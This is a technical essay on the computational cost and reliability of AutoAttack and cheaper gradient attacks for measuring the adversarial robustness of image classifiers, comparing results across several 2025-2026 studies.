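In work presented in July 2025, Melis and colleagues tested how much each part of AutoAttack contributes. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU and four models. Three were adversarially trained networks from RobustBench: a WideResNet-28-10, a smaller PreActResNet-18 and a vision transformer, XCiT-L12. The fourth was a ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all, which they included because it masks its gradients.

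They report an attack success rate, the share of all 1,000 images that the model gets wrong after the attack. This includes images it gets wrong without any attack, so subtracting the rate from 100% gives robust accuracy. On the WideResNet, for example, success rose from 28.6% with APGD-CE to 32.2% with the full ensemble, which means that robust accuracy fell from 71.4% to 67.8%. These are the converted results for an l-infinity limit of 8/255, with the running time up to each stage:

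| Attacks run | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 71.4%, 74 s | 61.2%, 20 s | 59.7%, 213 s | 35.7%, 22 s |
| and APGD-T | 67.8%, 556 s | 58.6%, 139 s | 58.2%, 1,392 s | 24.4%, 193 s |
| and FAB-T | 67.8%, 1,258 s | 58.6%, 308 s | 58.1%, 3,110 s | 24.4%, 359 s |
| and Square Attack | 67.8%, 2,449 s | 58.6%, 548 s | 58.1%, 6,046 s | 13.5%, 672 s |

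On the adversarially trained models, APGD-T caused nearly all of the further drop in robust accuracy after APGD-CE. FAB-T fooled one more image on the XCiT network, and Square Attack fooled none on any of the three. These two attacks took about three quarters of the running time. Under an l2 limit of 0.5, APGD-T lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.1 to 1.8 points, while FAB-T and Square Attack did not lower it.

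Running only APGD-CE would have made the WideResNet evaluation 33 times faster but overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 3.6 points. The overestimate was at least 2.6 points for the PreActResNet and 1.6 for the XCiT, so the PreActResNet's lead over the XCiT shrank from 1.5 points under APGD-CE alone to 0.5 under the full ensemble.

For the k-winners-take-all model, by contrast, APGD-CE alone gave a robust accuracy of 35.7%, more than two and a half times the full ensemble's figure. APGD-T lowered the accuracy by 11.3 points, and Square Attack lowered it by another 10.9.

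This model is also the exception to the calculation of passes. The 13.5% of images that survived every attack should alone have brought Square Attack's average to at least 675 passes per test image, but Melis and colleagues counted only 551. Square Attack's running time suggests that this count is too low, since 312 seconds would have been enough for about 1,100 passes at the average pace of the first three attacks.

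On the other models, the number of passes is a good guide to running time. Square Attack never computes a gradient, but its passes took only about 8% less time than the average for the other attacks on the WideResNet and the XCiT. On the PreActResNet, they took 24% less.

The experiment also tested two smaller features, random starting points and Expectation over Transformation. Switching them on or off usually changed the success rate by 0.1 points or less on the ordinary models. The result for Expectation over Transformation is little evidence about randomised defences, because the version tested added only about one pass per image to APGD-CE, while averaging 20 gradients before every step would have multiplied APGD's computation.

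### From seconds to GPU-hours

Defence papers usually report results on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At the speeds Melis and colleagues measured, evaluating the WideResNet on that set would take about 12 minutes with APGD-CE and 6.8 hours with AutoAttack. Evaluating the XCiT would take 36 minutes with APGD-CE and 16.8 hours with AutoAttack.

The difference matters most when comparing many models. Fifty models like the WideResNet would need about 10 GPU-hours with APGD-CE, 77 with both forms of APGD and 340 with the full ensemble, which is about two weeks on a single GPU.

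The RobustBench organisers published running times of their own, from single Tesla V100 GPUs, an older type. They used 5,000 images for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues report:

| Dataset and limit | Network | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 6.6 hours |
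| ImageNet, l-infinity | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 1.6 hours |

The two CIFAR-10 models share an architecture, so most of the difference in their running times should come from their robustness. The formula predicts that the more robust one takes 25% longer, and it took 28% longer. The ImageNet evaluation was quick because the network was small, there were half as many images, and about three quarters of them ended up misclassified.

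Evaluators rarely need to repeat these runs. When the organisers ran each evaluation with four random seeds, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points.

Attacks can require too much computation when the model itself is slow. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, studied a system that fits a small neural network to each input and then classifies that network's parameters, so every forward pass includes an optimisation. That optimisation can take hundreds of steps, so computing exact gradients through it is very slow or needs more memory than the attacker has.

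Croce and Hein described AutoAttack's computational budget as similar to the average in the defence papers they examined. The developers of one defence had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations. If each iteration takes two passes, this comes to 72,000 passes for an input that survives, more than seven times as many as AutoAttack needs. The two attacks gave almost the same robust accuracy, 52.81% for the PGD variant and 52.84% for AutoAttack.

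### When two attacks might be enough

Melis and colleagues recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on ordinary robust models, and keeping the full ensemble for when the evaluator suspects gradient masking. On the WideResNet, running only those two attacks would have cut the running time by 77% without changing the result.

They acknowledge that they tested only a few models and part of one dataset. FAB-T and Square Attack failed to fool the WideResNet on any of the 678 images that reached them, but with a sample this small, they could still succeed on up to about 0.4% of such images in general, which would lower robust accuracy by 0.3 points.

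The choice of dataset may matter more. On MNIST, Croce and Hein found that Square Attack alone left a lower robust accuracy than APGD-T on eight of nine models, by 0.6 to 5.6 points. One of the eight was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a standard robust model. APGD-T also fell short on some CIFAR-10 defences. It left one with 29.73% robust accuracy, while FAB-T left it with 29.10% and all four attacks together left it with 26.93%.

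The recommendation also assumes that evaluators can tell which models mask their gradients. Developers often can't tell even for their own defences, as Athalye and colleagues' 2018 study showed. For example, the paper that introduced k-winners-take-all reported 52.4% robust accuracy for its network, but AutoAttack later measured 18.50% on the same network.

AutoAttack warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. When Croce and colleagues described this feature, the k-winners-take-all network was the only model on their leaderboard that had triggered it. Such cases therefore seem to be rare among models that meet the leaderboard's entry conditions, which exclude several kinds of defence that tend to mask gradients. A new defence may not meet those conditions, and an evaluator who leaves out Square Attack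 because the model looks ordinary won't see the warning.

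## How evaluators shorten the evaluation, and the reasons they give

The running time of an AutoAttack evaluation depends on the number of attacks, the iterations in each, the number of test images and the time per pass. Evaluators reduce any of these, often several at once. Most give a reason, usually the running time or an earlier paper that made the same reduction.

### Three cuts at once

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) describes in unusual detail how its evaluation was shortened. The paper proposes a new final layer for robust networks and tests it on RobustBench models with a single RTX 4090 GPU. It omits FAB, runs 40 attack steps instead of 100, and uses a fixed random subset of 2,500 CIFAR test images, a quarter of the full test set.

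The paper drops FAB because it posed no threat to the models under test. It attributes the other two cuts to "our limited computational resources", and justifies the lower step count by arguing that attacks on vulnerable inputs usually succeed early and that extra steps rarely break the rest. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, had set a precedent by leaving out FAB and using the same 40 steps.

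Sampling probably saved the most, since using a quarter of the images cuts the work by 75%. If the paper ran APGD-T in its usual nine runs and gave Square Attack its usual 5,000 queries, a surviving input needs 5,800 passes instead of 9,727, a saving of 40%. Together, the cuts reduce the work to about 15% of the standard evaluation.

The paper estimates that its scores are about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's and attributes this to borderline inputs on which the shorter attack no longer fools the model. The sample could also explain some of the difference. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, the score on a random quarter of the test set typically differs from the score on the whole set by about 0.8 points in either direction.

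### Two attacks under the name of four

Shortcuts are common in work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) compared five ways of making CLIP robust on ImageNet and 16 other datasets, for a total of 85 evaluations. They tested 1,000 random images per dataset because of AutoAttack's "high computational cost", as Schlarmann and colleagues had done. Their tables call the attack AutoAttack, but their appendix lists only the two APGD losses and omits FAB-T and Square Attack.

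*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) does the same, citing "established protocols". It uses APGD-CE and APGD-DLR "with manageable computational cost" and calls the pair "the AutoAttack ensemble". A reader who accepts that label may compare the results with RobustBench figures that come from four attacks.

*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) confuses the two in the opposite way, citing AutoAttack but abbreviating it as APGD. It tests with PGD, APGD and an adaptive version of APGD that masks words such as "the" and "of" in the input text. Some of its tasks, such as finding the object that a phrase describes, have no fixed list of classes. Attacks that target each wrong class in turn cannot be applied to these tasks directly, so computing time is not the only obstacle to using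 the full ensemble.

Some evaluators use only one loss. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports results for APGD with cross-entropy only, "for simplicity", after finding "only marginal differences" from DLR. Others rely on plain PGD. *AGC* (2026), a defence that corrects CLIP's inputs at test time, reports an average robust accuracy of 82.9% under 100-step PGD, more than 40 points above two earlier defences of the same kind. PGD alone cannot show how much of that lead comes from gradient masking.

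Testing tools and benchmarks build in similar choices. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing tool whose l-infinity attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD and APGD. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. It runs PGD and two versions adapted to segmentation, SegPGD and CosPGD, for 20 iterations each. One model, Mask2Former, scored slightly higher than the others under PGD, but the paper concludes that it is "merely harder to attack".

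### Sixteen-bit attacks

Evaluators also save computation by running the model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, which halves the memory for each number and is usually faster on modern GPUs. Schlarmann and colleagues used 16-bit evaluations for CLIP. Waseda and colleagues later switched every evaluation to 32 bits because they found that this gave "significantly stronger attacks", but they do not report the size of the difference.

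They do not explain the effect, but rounding could cause it. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so if the loss rises from 2.0000 to 2.0005, the stored value stays at 2. APGD then counts the step as a failure and may halve its step size too early.

Rounding can also reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero, as it does for models with very large logits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's logit must exceed the others by about 100 for this to happen, but in 16-bit arithmetic a lead of 20 is enough. A model can therefore appear more robust because the evaluator used lower-precision arithmetic.

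### A comparison of 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent study to use simpler attacks, *Beyond Accuracy*, and did not choose those attacks mainly to save computation. They scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration and adversarial robustness. To measure robustness, they attacked each model with FGSM and ten-step PGD at a limit of 8/255, divided the accuracy under each attack by the model's clean accuracy, and took the geometric mean of the two results.

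This score gives a weak attack considerable influence. If a model keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD, its score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, although PGD alone shows that it keeps at most 0.1.

Hesse and colleagues say that AutoAttack's success rate was "excessively high for our purposes". AutoAttack pushed the scores of nearly every model without adversarial training below 0.1, so there was little difference between them. They also cite earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Their first objection is reasonable for a study of mostly ordinary models, but a smaller perturbation limit would also have spread the scores out, without weakening the attack.

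To their credit, they ran AutoAttack as well and checked whether their conclusions held. They compared groups of matched models, such as the same architectures with and without adversarial training. These are five of the ten comparisons:

| Change from the first group to the second | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 0.12 to 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.68 |
| Ordinary to self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.07 |
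| Ordinary to semi-supervised training | 0.13 to 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.04 |
| Ordinary training to a 600-epoch recipe called A1 | 0.12 to 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Standard to vision-language models | 0.18 to 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.01 |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that nearly all their findings hold under AutoAttack. The direction of the effect is the same in most comparisons, but the size can be very different. The A1 recipe seems to give almost as much robustness as adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, but almost none of that gain remains under AutoAttack. The gains from self-supervised and semi-supervised training are statistically significant under the simpler attacks but disappear under AutoAttack. The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers lists identical scores for both methods, which looks like a copying error.

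They also checked how robustness relates to the other eight qualities across all the models, and every statistically significant correlation held. The order of the models changed substantially, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two robustness scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

In the first row of the table, adversarially trained models scored *higher* under AutoAttack, which should not happen if both methods use the same perturbation limit. AutoAttack probably ran with a smaller one, perhaps the 4/255 that is standard on ImageNet. If so, the correlation of 0.64 reflects a change of limit as well as a change of attack, and does not measure how well FGSM and PGD would substitute for AutoAttack at the same limit.

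### A benchmark that kept AutoAttack

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods of fast adversarial training, which are designed to match ordinary adversarial training with less computation. Pan and Yao used each method to train networks with three random seeds on up to three datasets, 186 networks in all. They evaluated these networks with PGD, AutoAttack and a further attack called CR, rather than with a single attack.

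This was practical because the networks were small. AutoAttack would take about an hour and a quarter on a CIFAR-10 model with 48% robust accuracy, at the speed Melis and colleagues measured for a network of similar size. Pan and Yao took between half an hour and two hours to train one such model.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than 50-step PGD for all 21 methods. The median difference was 5.2 points, but the differences ranged from 2.0 points for standard adversarial training to 13.1 for SSAT and 14.7 for ELLE. Pan and Yao warn that PGD alone "may overestimate true robustness".

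ELLE's results also suggest that a weaker attack can hide a near-total loss of robustness in one run. Across three seeds, its robust accuracy averaged 47.19% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 8.82 points, and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% and one at 3%, and the PGD figures with two at about 52% and one at 37%. If that is what happened, PGD made a network with almost no robustness look only somewhat worse than the other two.

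### What the savings can buy

Evaluators can use the time saved by a shorter evaluation to gather other evidence, which makes the case for it stronger than the time saving alone would. On the WideResNet in the last section, one AutoAttack evaluation took as long as 33 evaluations with APGD-CE. In that time, evaluators could use APGD-CE to test eleven versions of a defence with three seeds each.

Extra seeds can matter more than extra attacks. One of Pan and Yao's methods, FGSM-RS, had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across seeds under AutoAttack. APGD-CE overestimated the robust accuracy of Melis and colleagues' three ordinary robust models by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Training FGSM-RS once and evaluating it perfectly could therefore easily give a less accurate result than training it several times and using APGD-CE. But FGSM-RS is unusual, as the standard deviation was below one point for 17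 of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10.

Evaluations that need less compute also let small laboratories take part. *Does simple trump complex?*, by researchers in South Africa, used a VGG-16 network because larger ones exceeded their budget. They trained many versions with different settings, used APGD-CE to choose among them, and ran AutoAttack on the chosen models. If they had been required to run AutoAttack on every version, they could not have tried as many ideas.

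Shorter evaluations also often give measured results close to AutoAttack's. *SDM* (2026) introduces an attack that was on average 0.25% weaker than AutoAttack and used 15% to 20% of the computation. *Stop Walking in Circles!* found that most of its PGD results on ImageNet were within 1% of RobustBench's AutoAttack scores. In *Does simple trump complex?*, a model trained with the DyART method had a robust accuracy of 33.52% under APGD-CE and 33.24% under AutoAttack.

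Finally, comparing two defences does not require the exact robust accuracy of either. If a single gradient attack overestimates both by two points, their difference is still correct. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* relies on this argument when it says its cuts do not affect comparisons because "all models follow exactly the same evaluation settings".

### Sampling error and attack error

That argument works much better for a smaller test set than for a weaker attack. Suppose an evaluator tests n random images and measures a robust accuracy of p. The standard error, the typical distance between this figure and the one a very large test set would give, is

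√( p · (1 − p) / n )

At 60% robust accuracy, the standard error from sampling images is about 1.5 points for 1,000 images, 1.0 for 2,500 and 0.5 for 10,000. Sampling is equally likely to raise or lower the measured accuracy, and anyone who knows the number of images can calculate the standard error. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) accepts this kind of error by running AutoAttack on 1,024 images, but keeps all four of its attacks, partly for their diversity.

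A comparison between two defences can be more precise than their individual scores if both are tested on the same images. Suppose defences A and B give different outcomes on 80 of 1,000 images, with A right on 50 and B on 30. A leads by 20 images, or two percentage points. The images on which they agree cancel out, so the standard error of the lead is about √80 ≈ 9 images, or 0.9 points. With a separate random sample for each defence, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

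The fixed sample in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* was therefore a good choice, though it cannot reliably show very small differences. The smallest improvement in the paper is 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, a net gain of ten images out of 2,500. If the old and new versions disagreed on 100 images, the standard error of that gain would also be ten images.

Published accuracy without an attack (clean accuracy) can serve as a rough check on sampling. For one CLIP model that Waseda and colleagues tested, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 50.6% on the 1,000-image sample and 53.63% in a separate test that they describe as using all images. The difference is about two standard errors, which is large but plausible. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.5% and 70.9%, more than four standard errors apart, so something other than the stated sample size probably differed between the two tests.

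Unlike sampling error, the error from a weak attack always inflates robust accuracy and does not shrink with more images. Suppose a defence's true robust accuracy is 60%, and an attack misses adversarial examples on another 2% of inputs. With 1,000 images, the evaluator would typically report 62%, give or take 3 points at 95% confidence, a range that includes the true value. With 10,000 images, the range shrinks to 61% to 63%, which excludes it.

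Using the same settings for every defence does not solve this problem. If r is a defence's true robust accuracy and m is the share of inputs on which the attack missed an adversarial example, the measured lead of A over B is, apart from sampling error,

(r_A − r_B) + (m_A − m_B)

The second bracket is zero only if the attack misses equally often on both defences, which identical settings do not guarantee. In *Does simple trump complex?*, APGD-CE overestimated the DyART model's robust accuracy by at least 0.28 points. Another model with the same VGG-16 architecture had 49.26% robust accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.13% under AutoAttack. Under APGD-CE, this model scored well above the DyART model, and testing on more images would not have corrected the ranking.

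The choice of software can add to the attack error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that APGD is close to the best attack available when run from its original code or the AdvLib library, but that the version in the ART library suffers a "drastic performance degradation". An evaluator who runs only the ART version has no second attack that might reveal the fault.

Keeping AutoAttack but testing on fewer images adds sampling error. For a CIFAR-10 model with 60% robust accuracy, APGD-CE on all 10,000 test images takes up to two million passes. With that many passes, the full AutoAttack can cover only about 340 images, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. This is similar to APGD-CE's overestimates for Melis and colleagues' ordinary robust models. However, the evaluator can calculate the sampling error in advance, while the attack error is unknown until someone runs a stronger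 attack.

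## Why a single attack misjudges some defences more than others

Gradient attacks such as APGD miss more adversarial examples on some defences than on others because each step uses only the value of the loss and its slope at one point. Training methods change both, often as a side effect, so the same attack can work well on one network and fail on another.

### When the gradient vanishes

APGD-CE needs a usable gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Since the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, we can regroup the formula given earlier for this gradient:

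∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Each term points in the direction that closes the gap between the correct class and one wrong class, and its weight is the probability of that wrong class. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so they all shrink towards zero as p_y, the model's confidence in the correct class, nears 1.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the correct logit leads the other nine by the same amount. The softmax probabilities of those nine classes, which weight their terms in the gradient, add up to about 0.06 if the lead is 5, 0.0004 if it is 10, and 2 × 10⁻⁸ if it is 20. At a lead of 20, the correct class's probability p_y is so close to 1 that single precision rounds it to exactly 1, and that class's term disappears from the gradient. At a lead of about 100, the other terms round to zero as well, and the attack has no direction to follow.

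This happened to a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, on which Croce and Hein restored PGD's strength by dividing the logits by a constant. The network classifies 81.30% of clean test images correctly. APGD-CE reduced this only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. The developers themselves had reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%. An evaluator using APGD-CE alone would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 39 points.

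The adversarial examples that PGD found after the division had already existed before it. Changing the loss to DLR also worked, with untargeted APGD reducing accuracy to 44.50%.

Most adversarially trained networks don't have this problem, because they are rarely so confident. Croce and colleagues found that most l-infinity robust models on their leaderboard were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their predicted probabilities implied. Only two models in that analysis were overconfident, and one of them was an undefended network. This helps explain why APGD-CE gives reasonable results on so many robust models but fails completely on a few.

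### Raising the loss without changing the answer

An attack can also have a perfectly good gradient and follow it to the wrong place. For an l-infinity attack only the signs of the gradient matter, so we can divide the gradient by the positive number 1 − p_y:

direction = Σ_{i≠y} wᵢ·∇zᵢ − ∇z_y, where wᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_y)

Because the weights wᵢ add up to 1, APGD-CE lowers the correct logit and raises a weighted average of *all* the wrong ones. But to change the model's answer, a single wrong logit has to exceed the correct one, and raising the average is not always the best way to do that.

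Suppose a model has three classes, A, B and C, where A is correct, and the logits start at 1.1, 0 and 0. The attacker can either raise both wrong logits by 1, or raise B's by 1.4 while lowering C's by 1.

| Point | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1, 0, 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.51 | A |
| Raise B and C | 1.1, 1, 1 | 36%, 32%, 32% | 1.03 | A |
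| Raise B, lower C | 1.1, 1.4, −1 | 40%, 55%, 5% | 0.91 | B |

The loss is higher at the point where the attack fails than at the point where it succeeds, and it also rises faster towards the failed point at the start. B and C both have a weight of 0.2, so the loss initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 towards the failed point and 0.2 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.08 towards the successful one. A loss based on the gap between B and A would have favoured the successful point.

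If the correct class's probability is above 1/2, the model is right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the model is wrong, because some other class must have a higher probability. Between these values the model may be right or wrong. This uncertain range corresponds to a cross-entropy loss between ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. With two classes the range is empty, so the problem cannot occur.

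One would therefore expect APGD-CE to do worse on datasets with more classes, and recent results fit this. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked adversarially trained networks with several forms of APGD. These are the robust accuracies for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

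| Dataset | Classes | APGD-CE | Untargeted APGD, DLR loss | APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.29% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.28% |

APGD-CE overestimated robust accuracy by at least 3.0 points on CIFAR-10, 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. The number of classes does not fully explain these differences, because SVHN has as many classes as CIFAR-10 but a larger gap, and the datasets also differ in other ways. The results for untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, in the middle column, are better evidence that the loss matters. This attack took practically the same time as APGD-CE but closed between half and 85% of the gap to APGD-T. With an l2 limit of about 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the gap between APGD-CE and APGD-T was less than one point.

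### An attack on the gap itself

*SDM* (May 2026) proposes sequential difference maximisation, an attack that targets the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival. It gives a real case in which a failed attack had a higher loss than a successful one. At one point near a CIFAR-10 image, the correct class had a probability of 30.25% and the next class 20.24%, so the attack had failed, with a loss of 1.196. At another, the correct class had 34.74% and a wrong class 57.45%, so the attack had succeeded, but the loss was only 1.057.

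To see how common such high-loss failures are, the developers trained six CIFAR-10 networks and looked for images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. The three networks with published counts each had between 173 and 215 of these images, depending on the network and the other attack. In every comparison, PGD's failed points had a higher average loss than the other attack's successful ones. The developers put the rate of such failures at 1.5% to 3% of images.

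SDM fooled the networks on about nine in ten of the images where PGD had failed and an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss had succeeded. This figure overstates SDM's advantage because the comparison includes only images that PGD missed, and any sufficiently different attack should do well on those. When PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack were compared on a ResNet-34, 1.84% of all images fooled the network only under PGD and 1.57% only under the Carlini–Wagner attack. So aiming at the gap between two classes, as the Carlini–Wagner loss does, isn't enough to make an attack stronger overall.

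The developers' explanation is that the attack has two goals, lowering the correct class's probability P_y and raising the highest wrong probability P_τ. The best directions for the two overlap only partly, and they argue that an attack pursuing both at once tends to get stuck. SDM therefore divides its steps into stages, each starting where the last one ended. The first stage simply lowers P_y. In stage n, from the second onwards, the loss for an attack that has not yet succeeded is

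( P_τ − P_y ) / ( P_τ − P₍ₙ₎ + ζ )

where P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th highest probability and ζ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

In stage 2, the second-highest probability is P_τ, so the denominator is just the constant and the attack maximises the plain difference. In stage 3, the denominator is the distance between the best wrong class and the third-placed class. The numerator is negative while the attack is failing, so a larger denominator brings the loss closer to zero. The attack therefore pushes the third-placed class down, which leaves more probability for the best wrong class. Stages 4 and 5 do the same to the fourth- and fifth-placed classes. If the model's answer has already changed, the loss uses a different denominator, which keeps the attack pushing in the same direction.

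A 500-step run goes through these five stages four times, with 25 steps per stage. The step size stays fixed at 2/255, as in ordinary PGD, so any advantage over APGD must come mainly from the losses and their order.

### Results by defence

The developers tested plain adversarial training and three variants of it, called MART, HAT and LOAT. MART gives special treatment to training images that the model misclassifies. They gave every attack 500 steps in total, which for APGD meant ten runs of 50. The paper lists success rates, which convert to these robust accuracies for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10:

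| Defence | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | APGD | SDM | APGD minus SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 42.12% | 41.86% | 41.64% | 39.69% | 1.95 |
| MART | 48.50% | 42.30% | 47.54% | 41.41% | 6.13 |
| HAT | 51.21% | 46.04% | 50.38% | 45.34% | 5.04 |
| LOAT | 53.15% | 49.07% | 52.46% | 47.32% | 5.14 |

MART is 5.90 points more robust than plain adversarial training under APGD, but only 1.72 points more robust under SDM and 0.44 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. More than two thirds of MART's improvement under APGD comes from adversarial examples that APGD missed.

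Across two architectures and three datasets, the difference between APGD and SDM was always smallest for plain adversarial training, though in one case by just 0.01 points. AutoAttack results confirm this for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where APGD overestimated the robustness of plain adversarial training by at least 1.4 points and that of each of the other three defences by at least 5.4.

The paper does not name the loss its APGD used, but it was almost certainly cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, APGD stayed within one point of cross-entropy PGD for every defence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack was more than five points stronger than APGD on the MART network above. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, supports this reading. Its MART network had a robust accuracy of 53.19% under APGD-CE, 49.64% under untargeted APGD with the DLR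 loss, and 47.65% under SDM. Changing the loss alone removed almost two thirds of the difference between APGD-CE and SDM. The large gaps in the 2026 paper are therefore evidence against APGD-CE, but they reveal little about APGD-T, which neither paper tested on its own.

The two papers report different gaps for HAT. In the 2025 paper, a HAT-trained WideResNet-28-10 had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 only 0.90 points higher under APGD-CE than under SDM. In the 2026 paper, the gap was 5.04 points for a network with the same architecture and training method. The overestimate therefore depends on the particular trained network as well as the training method, so a standard figure for each defence can't correct for it.

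SDM's advantage also depends on the perturbation limit. In the 2026 paper's results, APGD is slightly ahead of SDM on the plain adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 16/255 and above, although the paper describes SDM as the strongest attack at every limit. This is probably because a larger limit lets APGD push the correct class's probability so low that some other class must have a higher one. Under an l2 limit of 1.0, twice the usual one, SDM still beat APGD by 6 to 8 points on MART, HAT and LOAT for the WideResNet, but by only 1.1 points on plain adversarial training.

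The differences were smaller on ImageNet. The accuracy of a robust Swin-L, a large vision transformer, was 31.95% under APGD, 29.69% under SDM and 29.48% under AutoAttack. On one GPU, SDM took 3.12 hours and AutoAttack took 111.92 hours.

### How label smoothing inflates the score

Comparing MART with plain adversarial training cannot show which part of the training makes cross-entropy attacks miss more. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture with and without label smoothing. This common technique sets the target for the correct class below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes.

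Label smoothing raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the researchers' own stronger attack, robust accuracy went from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gain of almost six points was entirely an artefact of the weaker attack. For a network without adversarial training, label smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from zero to 10.86%, but the stronger attack still fooled that network on every image.

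The three-class example suggests why. If a network gives all wrong classes similar probabilities, an attack on cross-entropy raises them together, and none overtakes the correct class. Ma and colleagues describe a related cause called imbalanced gradients. An attack can change the answer by lowering the correct logit or raising a wrong one. If these require opposite changes to a pixel, the larger gradient determines the direction, and the attack may end at an input the model still classifies correctly.

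They tested this by attacking with each half of the objective separately. On four defences, raising the highest wrong logit and ignoring the correct one worked better than attacking the gap between the two. On these models, cross-entropy did about as well as an attack that only lowered the correct logit.

Imbalance can also affect the DLR loss, because it combines the same two logits. On one of these defences, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss left accuracy at 50.54%, against 39.91% for Ma and colleagues' untargeted attack. The targeted version left it at 35.94%. Trying each wrong class gives the attack several gradients to follow, and at least one of them often works.

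### Gradients that describe only one point

A k-winners-take-all network defeats gradient attacks whatever loss they use. Suppose a layer has activations 2.00, 1.51, 1.50 and 0.30, and k is 2. The layer passes on the two largest, 2.00 and 1.51, and sets the others to zero. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 1.52, the third unit's output jumps from zero to 1.52 and the second unit's output drops from 1.51 to zero.

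The output of a k-winners-take-all layer jumps when the set of winning units changes, whereas a ReLU unit's output falls gradually to zero before the unit switches off. A gradient describes how the output changes while the same units keep winning, so it contains no information about the jumps. Because the jumps occur in many layers, the gradient at one point may be almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away. APGD's long early steps can cross many jumps at once, and the gradients that guide its shorter later steps may be no more useful.

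Square Attack avoids the problem because it compares the model's scores at points it has tried, which explains why it beat both forms of APGD on the network that Croce and Hein tested. Spending more computation on gradients did not help much. Nine targeted runs with the DLR loss were slightly weaker than five untargeted ones.

Extra random searches lowered the measured robust accuracy a great deal. Croce and Hein reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images by running Square Attack with ten restarts of up to 10,000 queries each. Croce and colleagues later reached 7.40% with 30 restarts. Compared with that figure, the standard ensemble overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by at least 11 percentage points, and APGD-CE alone by more than 32. If each of the 30 restarts had the usual 5,000 queries, an image that survived them all took 150,000 forward passes, about fifteen times as many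 as a whole AutoAttack evaluation.

This case led Croce and colleagues to add AutoAttack's warning about Square Attack. Its threshold of 0.2 points is 20 images in a test set of 10,000. A warning means the model may need an adaptive attack, and RobustBench marks the model's entry accordingly.

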